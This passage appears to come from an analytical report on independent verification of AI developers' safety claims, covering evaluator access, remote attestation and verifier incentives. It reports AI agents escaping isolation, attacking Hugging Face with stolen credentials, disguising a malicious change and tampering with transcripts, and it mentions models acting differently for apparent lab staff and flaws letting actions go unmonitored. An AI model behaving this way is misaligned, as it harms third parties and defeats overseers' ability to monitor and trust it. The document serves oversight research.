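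The paper recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Its estimate for AAL-2 assumed that the field would standardise its methods and find ways to protect companies' intellectual property. In September 2026, Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reported that there was still no standard for a rigorous AI audit. The field had therefore not met the first condition on time, though an auditor could do work of similar depth without a common standard. Access alone wouldn't bring even the embedded assessments at OpenAI to AAL-2, because auditors at that level also repeat a sample of the company's own tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one in use.

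### Three weeks with an API

In Brundage and colleagues' example of an AAL-1 conclusion, the auditors "found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks" after three weeks of testing through an API.

A reader can infer that the auditors looked for this ability and that their tests didn't reveal it. Three weeks would probably have been long enough to find out if the system readily produced new, working attacks in response to ordinary prompts. But the system may still be able to assist with such attacks, since an attacker with better tools, more computing power or three months might get more out of it. Because of the words "reliably" and "novel", a system that succeeds one time in twenty, or that helps only with well-known attacks, could fit the sentence and still be dangerous. The sentence also doesn't cover the developer's other models.

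How far the result should reassure anyone depends on how likely the tests were to find the ability if it was there. Let *p* be the probability that a reader gave to the ability beforehand, and *d* the probability that the tests would reveal it if it existed. If the tests never raise false alarms, the probability that remains after a clean result is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

A reader might start out thinking there is a 30% chance that a model has a certain ability. If the tests would reveal the ability nine times in ten when it is present, a clean result should lower her estimate to about 4%. If they would reveal it only three times in ten, she should still be at about 23%. The auditors could write the same sentence in both cases, so to help her they would need to describe how hard they tried to bring out the ability. Ideally, they would also run the same tests on a model known to have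 it, to see how often the tests reveal it.

Who is asking may also affect *d*. Krywko reports that in August 2026 the evaluator Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, so they wouldn't overturn a clean result from strong tests. But a system that mistakes the auditors for lab staff might show them slightly less than it would show an attacker.

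### What the public takes an audit to mean

Few people will do this arithmetic, and many will see only the words "independently audited". Accountants use the term "audit expectation gap" for the difference between what the public believes an audit establishes and what the auditor concluded. A common example is the belief that a clean opinion on a company's accounts rules out fraud.

The rules on wording are partly meant to prevent misreading. The PCAOB bans one form of qualified opinion because readers are likely to misunderstand it, and the IAASB requires practitioners to state that limited assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance. These rules suggest that standard-setters expect confusion, but they don't show how common it is or whether the warnings prevent it.

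The same belief about fraud would be badly wrong for an AAL-1 audit. Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits may detect honest errors but are less likely to detect intentional deception. At AAL-1, auditors accept the company's statements largely at face value, and their conclusions reveal relatively little about the company as a whole. A patient who hears that D "passed an audit" could easily think the auditors checked whether D was lying and examined everything D does.

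One objection to the whole scheme is that a formal grade makes shallow work look more authoritative than it is. D could buy three weeks of testing, receive a certificate marked AAL-1, and advertise an audit. Brundage and colleagues concede that AAL-1 work wouldn't count as an audit by the standards of some other fields. They reply that it still gives meaningful evidence compared with a company's self-assessment, and that explicit levels help readers see how far to rely on a result and which assumptions remain untested.

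The reply is right about readers who know the scale. A hospital's procurement team can learn what AAL-1 leaves out, and would be worse off with an ungraded report. The reply is less convincing about patients and the general public, who may see the word "audit" without the assurance level. American accountants reduce this problem by giving the two kinds of engagement different names, "examination" and "review". If AI auditors called AAL-1 work a review, D couldn't honestly advertise three weeks of API testing as an audit.

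## What the verifier sees and what it takes on trust

The verifier can check only as much as the developer's cooperation allows. Suppose the verifier wants to know whether the developer's logs include every session. It can run a hundred sessions of its own and look for them in the logs, a test that depends mostly on the verifier's own skill. It can ask the developer to confirm in writing that all the logs have been handed over, but then it relies on the developer's honesty. If the developer's servers have suitable chips, the verifier may also be able to get a signed record of the logging software they loaded, which requires trusting the company that made the chips. A hospital that reads the verifier's report needs to know which of these supports each finding.

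Until recently, evaluators did most of their testing from outside the developer. In June 2026, for example, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an API (METR, 2026). OpenAI also let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about risk. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's public summary.

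Embedded evaluators work inside the company instead. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says they have access comparable to an employee's, so they can observe models during training, follow deployment decisions and speak directly to staff. Like OpenAI, Anthropic says there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. For now, access depends on what each evaluator can negotiate.

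### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

OpenAI announced the first phase of its embedded assessments on 16 November 2026. The table combines OpenAI's description, as thezvi and ITPro quote it, with restrictions reported in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for its results.

| Assessor | Task | Access |
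|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of interventions in training, monitoring systems, and staff whom OpenAI selects |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
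| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs by analysing what happens inside the model | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, without further detail |

Under the terms Apollo has published, six people will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on evaluations, internal deployment and detectability. Each report will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property. It may also ask Apollo to redact confidential material, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects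 its conclusions.

These terms protect Apollo's conclusions better than its evidence. OpenAI might have a genuine commercial reason to remove the only log that would have convinced a sceptic. Readers would then have to trust Apollo's interpretation without being able to check whether it had misread the log, though this is still better than trusting OpenAI alone.

METR will set its own priorities, but only within the selected run, so a clean finding wouldn't cover OpenAI's other runs. OpenAI and METR have also reached a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, which would cover the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

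### How close this comes to an employee's access

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Many AI safety researchers think the November programme falls far short of that, according to NPR. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees. She also pointed out that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved approaches an assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

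Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, defended the programme, saying it gives deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims. OpenAI added that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't yet approved, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

Ahmad's answer works well when a known set of records can settle a claim. To find out whether a checkpoint schemes in tests, Apollo needs the checkpoint and has little need for Slack messages. The critics have the better argument about claims that something never happened, such as Apollo's claim about subversion during internal use. If a model did something odd while an engineer was using it and the monitor missed it, the only trace might be the engineer's message to a colleague. Apollo can't request a message it doesn't know about, and the engineer might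 hesitate to mention it if OpenAI had to be involved first.

thezvi welcomes the programme, because nobody forced OpenAI to start it and the partners are credible, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. On the announced terms that is right, since an ordinary employee doesn't need clearance to talk to a colleague.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) says the company has started to give a METR team employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may question these in public as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information. UA.News'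 *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

Even these six can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. If D imposed the same terms on V, V couldn't open the hospitals' sessions and would have to take D's count of oversteps on trust.

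Other evaluators at Anthropic see much less. The company is developing three tiers of access, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest. SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge publicly. A relying party who hears that a company "works with independent evaluators" should ask what those evaluators could access and whether they needed permission to publish.

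It is too early to say how much METR's new employee-like access improves its findings. METR published reviews of two sections of the August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. The existence of these reviews isn't evidence of what the access adds, because METR had been reviewing Anthropic's reports since October 2025, well before it had that access.

### METR's October proposal

The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that they disclose any redactions and limits on access. That month, METR also published a proposal for an alignment assessment, meant to establish the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents. Mother Jones reports that METR wanted outside experimenters to have the code and infrastructure an employee would typically have when studying similar questions, including training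 code and the company's simulation tools.

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment there would be "less expansive" than this proposal. OpenAI says assessors may receive source code where an evaluation needs it, but doesn't mention training code among the materials for METR's first assessment. If METR found that a model had learned to cheat, it could use the training code to repeat part of the training with a different reward and see whether the cheating still appeared. With only transcripts and checkpoints, METR could establish when the cheating began but would have more trouble establishing why.

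An evaluator can also have extensive access but little freedom to publish what it finds. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, but were escorted on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it.

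The public has outside evidence that vulnerabilities affected OpenAI's production safeguards. OpenAI says it has patched all of them, but METR and Redwood haven't verified the patches, so the public has to take OpenAI's word that the vulnerabilities are gone.

### Six days on the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began during an evaluation called ExploitGym, in which OpenAI's agents had to break into target programs. Many of the tasks were impossible. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

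*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an investigation at OpenAI by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. They had planned to spend two days there at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August to clear up questions and fill gaps in the data, bringing the total to six days. METR took no payment, but the team used roughly $400,000 in free API credits from OpenAI.

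OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, such as which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI set the period to be examined, from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the unsanctioned message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the agents' continuing intrusion into OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July. The investigators also didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, its planned remedies, or how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

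The investigators couldn't query the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted this model, so its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators also couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves, but they could request data, and they spoke in some depth with nine researchers.

The investigators' evidence improved between visits. At first they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. With that selection, they were unlikely to find behaviour that OpenAI hadn't thought to search for. On the third visit they received 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

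To test whether this set was complete, they then took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although many transcripts were missing small pieces. Even if they had traced all 100 messages, up to 3% of the board's messages could still have come from agents outside the set, by the 3/*n* rule.

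The check is a good one, but OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts. It would expose an accidental gap or a careless attempt to leave something out, but not a company that had removed the same agents from both. Agents had also tampered with some of the evidence by inserting false outputs into at least 7% of the transcripts, though all the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

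### Delegating the analysis to AI agents

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, so three people couldn't read them in six days. They delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages. Wijk and colleagues list this reliance on agents among their main limitations. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators caught these errors only after some time, and they expect that others remain.

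GPT-5.6 Sol was also under investigation itself, as the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave the change a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators noticed no outright lies in the analysis, but weren't confident they would have detected any.

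This weakness affects some findings more than others. A person can check a quotation from an agent against the transcript fairly quickly. A summary of what hundreds of agents were trying to achieve is much harder to check, because it depends on what the analysis agents selected for the investigators. Repeating part of the work with another developer's model would have reduced the risk that GPT-5.6 Sol was covering for copies of itself, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's model read its transcripts.

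Readers of the published version saw less than the investigators did. OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to thirty. At the start of the public version, the investigators state that, apart from the redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

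### Company statements

Wijk and colleagues usually tell readers when a fact came from OpenAI. For example, OpenAI "attested" that the transcripts were unredacted. The investigators saw no sign of redaction, which gives the claim some support. OpenAI also attested that the investigators weren't missing any critical steps between 26 June and 6 July. They had almost nothing to check this against, because they saw only one transcript from before 6 July.

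Verifiers need company statements like these because they can't check some facts by inspection. A verifier can read every log the developer hands over and still not know whether the developer withheld others. If the developer signs a statement that it withheld none, it will at least find it harder to claim later that the verifier misunderstood.

A company statement is a poor substitute for a test that an outsider could run. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute couldn't properly test whether GPT-5.5's safeguards worked in their final configuration. OpenAI said its own external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that this configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. That may well be true, but the public had to take OpenAI's word for it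 even though the institute had the expertise to check.

Apollo's rule for what employees say also relies on company statements. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a weekend in June. If OpenAI won't attest to this, Apollo can publish it only after confirming it independently, perhaps by finding that the monitor's records stop on Friday evening and resume on Monday. Even if it can't quote the conversation, Apollo now knows which weekend to examine.

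There is a reasonable case for the rule, since engineers can be mistaken and a published report shouldn't present a rumour as a finding. But the rule also gives OpenAI the final say over facts that employees know but that aren't recorded. If the monitor kept no records that month, Apollo could learn about the gap from three engineers and still be unable to report it.

### When the developer refuses to attest

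If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. How much readers can infer from the refusal depends on what Apollo asked OpenAI to confirm, so it is not necessarily an admission.

Let *t* be the probability, before the request, that a statement is true, and let *r* be the probability that the developer refuses to sign it even though it is true. If the developer never signs a false statement, the probability that the statement is false after a refusal is

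(1 − *t*) / (1 − *t* + *tr*).

Suppose Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm a favourable statement, such as that the monitor ran all year. A reader might think the statement is 90% likely to be true and expect that, if it is true, OpenAI would refuse to confirm it only 5% of the time, since confirming it would help the company. If OpenAI refuses, she should raise her probability that the statement is false from 10% to 69%.

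Suppose Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm the engineer's story that the monitor was off, and the reader thinks the story is 50% likely. If the story is true, OpenAI might still refuse 70% of the time to avoid embarrassment. If it is false, OpenAI must refuse, because confirming it would mean signing a false statement. A refusal therefore lowers the probability that the story is true slightly, from 50% to about 41%.

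Apollo could learn more by also asking OpenAI to attest to the opposite, that the monitor ran throughout the weekend. If the engineer was wrong, OpenAI should be glad to sign this, say 95% of the time. If it refuses to sign either statement, the engineer's story becomes about 93% likely.

These figures are only illustrations. A company can also have innocent reasons to refuse, since its lawyers may fear liability or it may need weeks of work to find the answer. If a developer refuses half of all requests to confirm true and favourable statements, a refusal raises the probability that such a statement is false from 10% to only about 18%. Apollo could help readers by publishing how many attestations it requested, how many OpenAI declined and, where its confidentiality terms allow, whether the disputed fact was favourable to OpenAI. Without this information, "OpenAI declined to attest" could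 reflect either legal caution or a serious problem.

### Remote attestation step by step

A chip can answer some questions that V would otherwise have to put to D. Many modern processors can create a trusted execution environment, a protected area of memory that even the machine's owner can't normally read or alter. In remote attestation, the processor produces a signed report that shows an outsider which software is running there. If V wants to know what D has loaded on a server, the process runs roughly as follows:

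1. Before selling the chip, the manufacturer gives it a secret signing key and issues a certificate that lets anyone recognise the chip's signatures.
2. When D loads software into the protected area, the hardware computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. This hash is the measurement.
3. V sends the server a random number that it has never used before.
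4. The chip signs the measurement together with V's number and returns the result.
5. V checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, confirms that the report contains its own number, and compares the measurement with the value it expected.

The random number prevents D from replaying a report that the chip signed last month, when different software was running. V receives a signature on the pair (*m*, *n*), where *m* is the measurement and *n* is the random number. V accepts the report only if the signature is valid, *n* is the number it sent, and *m* equals the expected value *m*\*.

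If D gives V the expected value *m*\*, a match establishes only that the chip loaded the program D intended. To know which program that is, V needs to read the source code, build the program itself and compute *m*\* from the result. A match then establishes that the server loaded the program V read, although V can still overlook a flaw in the code.

### Attestable audits

An attestable audit uses this method for a safety test. D doesn't want to give V a copy of M's weights, which a thief could copy, and V wants to keep its test questions from D, which could train M to answer them. Both can keep their secrets if they agree on a program that loads a model, runs it on the questions and scores the answers.

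The developer and the verifier each read the test program and check, through remote attestation, that the chip has loaded it. The developer then sends the weights and the verifier sends the questions, both encrypted so that only the program in the chip's protected area can read them. The program runs the test and writes a report containing the score, a hash of the weights and a hash of the questions, which the chip signs. The verifier learns the score without seeing the weights, and the developer never sees the questions.

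The hospital could use the signed report too. If its copy of M also runs in a protected area, the hospital can ask for the hash of the weights and compare it with the one in the report. If the program also hashes the filters and the list of tools, the hospital can find out whether D added a web browser after the test. For GPT-5.5, the UK institute could have used a comparison like this to check whether OpenAI launched a configuration the institute had tested. Someone would still have had to test a new configuration to find out whether its safeguards worked.

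Developers and evaluators have begun to try confidential testing, using more than one technique. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) mentions a confidential biosecurity benchmark for which the secure computation took just over a minute. It also quotes William Isaac, Sol Messing and Kristian Lum of Google DeepMind, who write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". They expect this guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity evaluations and evaluations by government bodies.

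A short computation is encouraging, but a list of questions is an easier case than M's work, which involves using a referral database, a calendar and other software for hours. If that software runs outside the protected area, the chip can prove which program sent it requests, but not that it responded as a real hospital's systems would.

### What the signature leaves open

V has to trust the manufacturer to keep its keys secret and to design the chip well. Security researchers have broken several such designs, sometimes by attaching equipment to the machine. Physical attacks are a particular concern because D, whose claim V is checking, owns the machines and can open them.

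Even with a perfect chip, the signature shows only that a certain program ran a certain test on certain weights and produced a certain score. The chip would still sign the result if V had chosen 300 tasks so easy that no model would overstep, or if V's badly written scoring rule had counted a break-in as a success. Running the test inside the protected area also doesn't prevent M from recognising V's questions as a test.

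Remote attestation is also of little use for verifying events that no chip measured at the time. Apollo can't use it to determine whether a finished training run rewarded subversion. For that, OpenAI would have needed hardware that recorded the data and rewards during the run.

The hardest thing to prove is that D has no undisclosed version of M. V can query a server that D connects to the test, but not one it doesn't know about. To rule out an undisclosed version, V would need a complete list of D's chips and a way to account for what each had been doing, which is close to what Brundage and colleagues propose for AAL-4. Even then, D could rent computers from someone else. If D's engineers ran their own version of M on those computers and it broke into the stranger's web server, every signature V had checked would still be valid.

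## What makes a verifier independent

Even if V could see everything at D, it might write a kinder report than the evidence deserved because it hoped D would hire it again. More access wouldn't solve that problem. Whether V is free to write a critical report depends on the answers to five questions:

1. Who selects V? If D does, it can look for a verifier with a reputation for leniency.
2. Who pays V, and in what form? Free computing time or other business from D can influence V as much as a fee.
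3. Who controls publication? If D can hold back a critical report, the hospital will see only the favourable ones.
4. Who can end the engagement? V may hesitate to press a question if D can dismiss it for asking.
5. Who disciplines bad work? If nobody can penalise V for a false report, V risks only its reputation.

A verifier can be independent in one of these respects and dependent in another. METR refused payment for investigating the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI could redact the public version of the report.

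### Conflict of interest and lack of competence

A verifier has a conflict of interest when it stands to gain from a particular answer, and it lacks competence when it doesn't have the skill, time or tools to find the right one. In many fields the pattern of errors helps to tell these apart, since a careless surveyor with nothing at stake will overstate the size of a plot about as often as he understates it. This doesn't work well for AI safety tests, because a careless search for dangerous behaviour usually finds nothing, which is also the result the developer wants.

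The two problems can also be connected. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, SecureBio said that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to test the Astra model, but that it received four. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. It was following AEF-1, a voluntary standard that asks evaluators to disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest. The standard also says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Nothing suggests that SecureBio slanted its findings, but it was short of time because the developer controlled the timetable. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

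### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Strong evidence about verifiers' incentives comes from factories in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant hires and pays its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to a reformed system.

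| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Who receives the report | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator |
| Who can dismiss the auditor | The plant | Not the plant |
| Who disciplines bad work | The regulator, which can decertify auditors but checks little | The regulator, with back-checks of 20% of readings and, in the second year, pay linked to accuracy |

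A back-check is a second measurement of the same pollutants at the same place. Engineering colleges that didn't compete for these audits did the back-checks unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

To check the ordinary system, the researchers also sent the colleges to some plants outside the reform. Ordinary auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, 29% of ordinary audit readings falsely showed compliance. The price of an audit was often too low to cover the required samples, so some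 auditors probably never took them.

The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. In a survey about six months after the last audits, emissions were also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues think the plants cut emissions because they expected the regulator to receive accurate reports. The regulator had a record of acting on violations, and in the year before the study about 10% of the plants had lost their water or electricity at least once as a penalty.

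Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution where the new rules applied. They evidently knew how to measure pollution, so incompetence doesn't explain the false readings in the ordinary audits.

The experiment tested the reform as a package, so it can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the back-checks, and if nobody checked the readings, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. The full package didn't end false reporting. Under the reform, 39% of auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

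### Which parts carry over to AI

A regulator could collect fees from every developer, pay verifiers from the common fund and assign them at random. A developer could then not reward a verifier for a favourable report by giving it more work. But Gujarat had 42 pollution audit firms in the first year, and any of them could measure the pollutants at a textile plant. AI verifiers are fewer and more specialised. If only one available organisation can test a model's knowledge of biology, random assignment will always select it.

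An assigned verifier would also need a right of access. Auditors in Gujarat visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons and took samples from its outlet and boiler stack. But a verifier checking an AI developer's claims might need the developer's help for months, and the developer could be slow to answer a verifier it hadn't chosen.

Back-checks also work for AI safety results that someone else can reproduce. A second team could give version 4.2 of M the same 300 tasks or recount the oversteps in a sample of logs, if D had kept that version and the logs. Apollo's claim that "training did not incentivize subversion" is harder to back-check, because two careful teams might study the same records and disagree, and no measurement could show which was right. Tying V's pay to agreement between the teams could even do harm, by rewarding V for guessing what the other team would conclude.

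This difference affects how severe a penalty has to be. Let *G* be what V gains from a false report, *q* the chance of a back-check, and *d* the chance that a back-check exposes the falsehood. V loses by lying, on average, only if the penalty *L* satisfies

*L* > *G* / (*qd*).

If 20% of readings are back-checked, as in Gujarat, and a back-check always exposes a false reading, the penalty must be more than five times the gain from a false reading to deter it. If a second team could prove only one in four of a verifier's false judgments wrong, the penalty would have to be more than 20 times the gain, which could bankrupt a small verifier.

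A supervisor could avoid part of this difficulty by planting faults. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which whoever hires an agent randomly changes something and sees whether the agent reports it. A supervisor might have D train a copy of M to open colleagues' mailboxes. The supervisor would know the fault was there and could check whether V noticed it. The test would catch incompetence as well as dishonesty, but only for the kinds of fault the supervisor thought to plant.

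### Competing verifiers and the rating agencies

In 2026 the US Supreme Court held that presidents may dismiss the leaders of independent federal agencies without cause. In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, Andrew Freedman responded that AI policy should stop trying to insulate regulators from politics and "insulate the facts" instead. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification organisations. Under his plan, Congress or a rulemaking agency would set standards and risk thresholds, and accredited private verifiers would compete to measure AI systems against them. The verifiers would report to CAISI, the government's centre for AI standards. Elected officials would still decide how safe is safe enough and what happens to a developer whose system falls short.

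Freedman expects competition to improve the science of measurement, because the verifiers best at finding risks and affordable remedies would keep getting work. A verifier that lost its independence would lose its accreditation. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, companies would opt in and gain a trusted signal and legal clarity in return.

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Keller Scholl compares AI auditors to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans and paid an agency to rate the bundles. If an analyst thought a bundle didn't deserve the top rating, the bank could take it to a more compliant agency. The government had certified the agencies, but being strict would have lost them customers immediately, while the penalties for leniency came about a decade later and never threatened their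 survival.

Two 2011 studies that Duflo and colleagues cite are consistent with Scholl's account. Griffin and Tang found that one rating agency's internal surveillance team had judged bundled loans more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, so the agency had the skill to do better. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one agency paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

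Scholl thinks AI buyers could have less reason to want strict checks than people who buy buildings. Building buyers usually want strict fire codes because they don't want their building to burn down. Some AI buyers might prefer a lightly checked product with more features, because much of the harm would fall on others. The hospital would lose little if M broke into the stranger's server, so she couldn't count on it to demand a strict verifier.

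The usual answer to concerns about a verifier's independence is that the government can withdraw a bad verifier's licence. This power is central to the proposal in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Developers would have to buy oversight from licensed private regulators, which could set requirements and penalise violations. Developers could switch regulators to get lower costs or better service. The government would set the outcomes that every regulator had to achieve, and could suspend, attach conditions to or revoke the licence of any regulator that failed.

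Hadfield and Clark write that for this threat to be realistic, the government needs enough expertise to judge the private regulators' results, and developers need other regulators to turn to when one loses its licence. They suggest that the government might limit any single regulator's share of the market.

Experience in Gujarat suggests that the first condition is hard to do without. The regulator there could already decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports and void their other reports, yet nearly three readings in ten falsely showed compliance. The power to withdraw licences is weak when nobody checks the work. Hadfield and Clark want the government to check private regulators' work, and for self-driving cars it could compare accident rates under different regulators. For biological weapons, they propose an expert group that would decide whether a verifier's work "warrants high confidence"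 that a model isn't vulnerable to misuse. Successful attacks would be rare, so the group would mostly have to rely on judgment that is difficult to back-check.

Scholl also objects that assigning verifiers at random would remove the competition that Fathom relies on for innovation. Gujarat offers a partial answer, since auditors there couldn't win clients but could earn more by being accurate. Where a supervisor could measure AI verifiers' accuracy, it could also pay the better ones more or give them more assignments. Scholl still has the stronger argument on the main point. As long as developers choose and pay verifiers, competition will reward leniency unless someone reliably detects it. Freedman himself concedes that accreditation "can curdle into a rubber stamp".

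Freedman's plan doesn't fully separate facts from politics. As he acknowledges, CAISI's leaders answer to the Commerce Secretary. If CAISI influenced accreditation, a secretary who disliked a finding could put pressure on the verifier that produced it. His safeguard is that states, Congress and the public could all use the same findings, but this works only if verifiers can publish them without permission.

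### How AI verifiers earn their living

METR is a nonprofit and says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees. But in a report that NPR quotes, it disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' computing power "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". Refusing fees doesn't make METR fully independent, because it still depends on developers for access. Founders and staff can also have personal ties to developers. For example, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI.

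According to Tech Policy Press, many assessors are small and could easily become financially dependent on the companies they assess. A large firm can afford to lose one evaluation contract, but it may have other business with the developer to protect. Accenture, for example, supplies embedded evaluators to Anthropic and has a separate arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict of interest.

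Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and requiring a cooling-off period for people who move between a developer and an auditor in either direction. They also propose standard contract terms that would make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor. They call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

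Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American public companies. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Staff of METR, Apollo, Transluce and Fathom co-wrote the paper, so some of the organisations that the nonprofit might supervise have helped to design it. Their expertise is useful, but others should have a say in how strict the rules are.

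Such a supervisor would deal with bad work but might not change who hires the auditor. The 2002 law that created the PCAOB let companies continue to choose and pay their auditors. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* instead proposes compulsory liability insurance, so that insurers would risk their own capital when they judge how safe a developer is. An insurer that misjudged M would have to pay if the stranger won damages from D, which gives it a reason to care about her that V lacks. That reason is weaker for harms too large for any policy to cover, or for which nobody could hold D liable.

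Lawmakers who rely on licensed verifiers will also have to consider how few there are. Connecticut's pilot scheme allows the state to approve up to five. Scholl notes that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms for fear of leaving too few in the market, and a state with five verifiers would have the same reason to hesitate to put one out of business. Fines, smaller allocations of work and published corrections of bad reports would be easier to use, and therefore more credible threats.

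## What a regulator, court or buyer may conclude from an attestation

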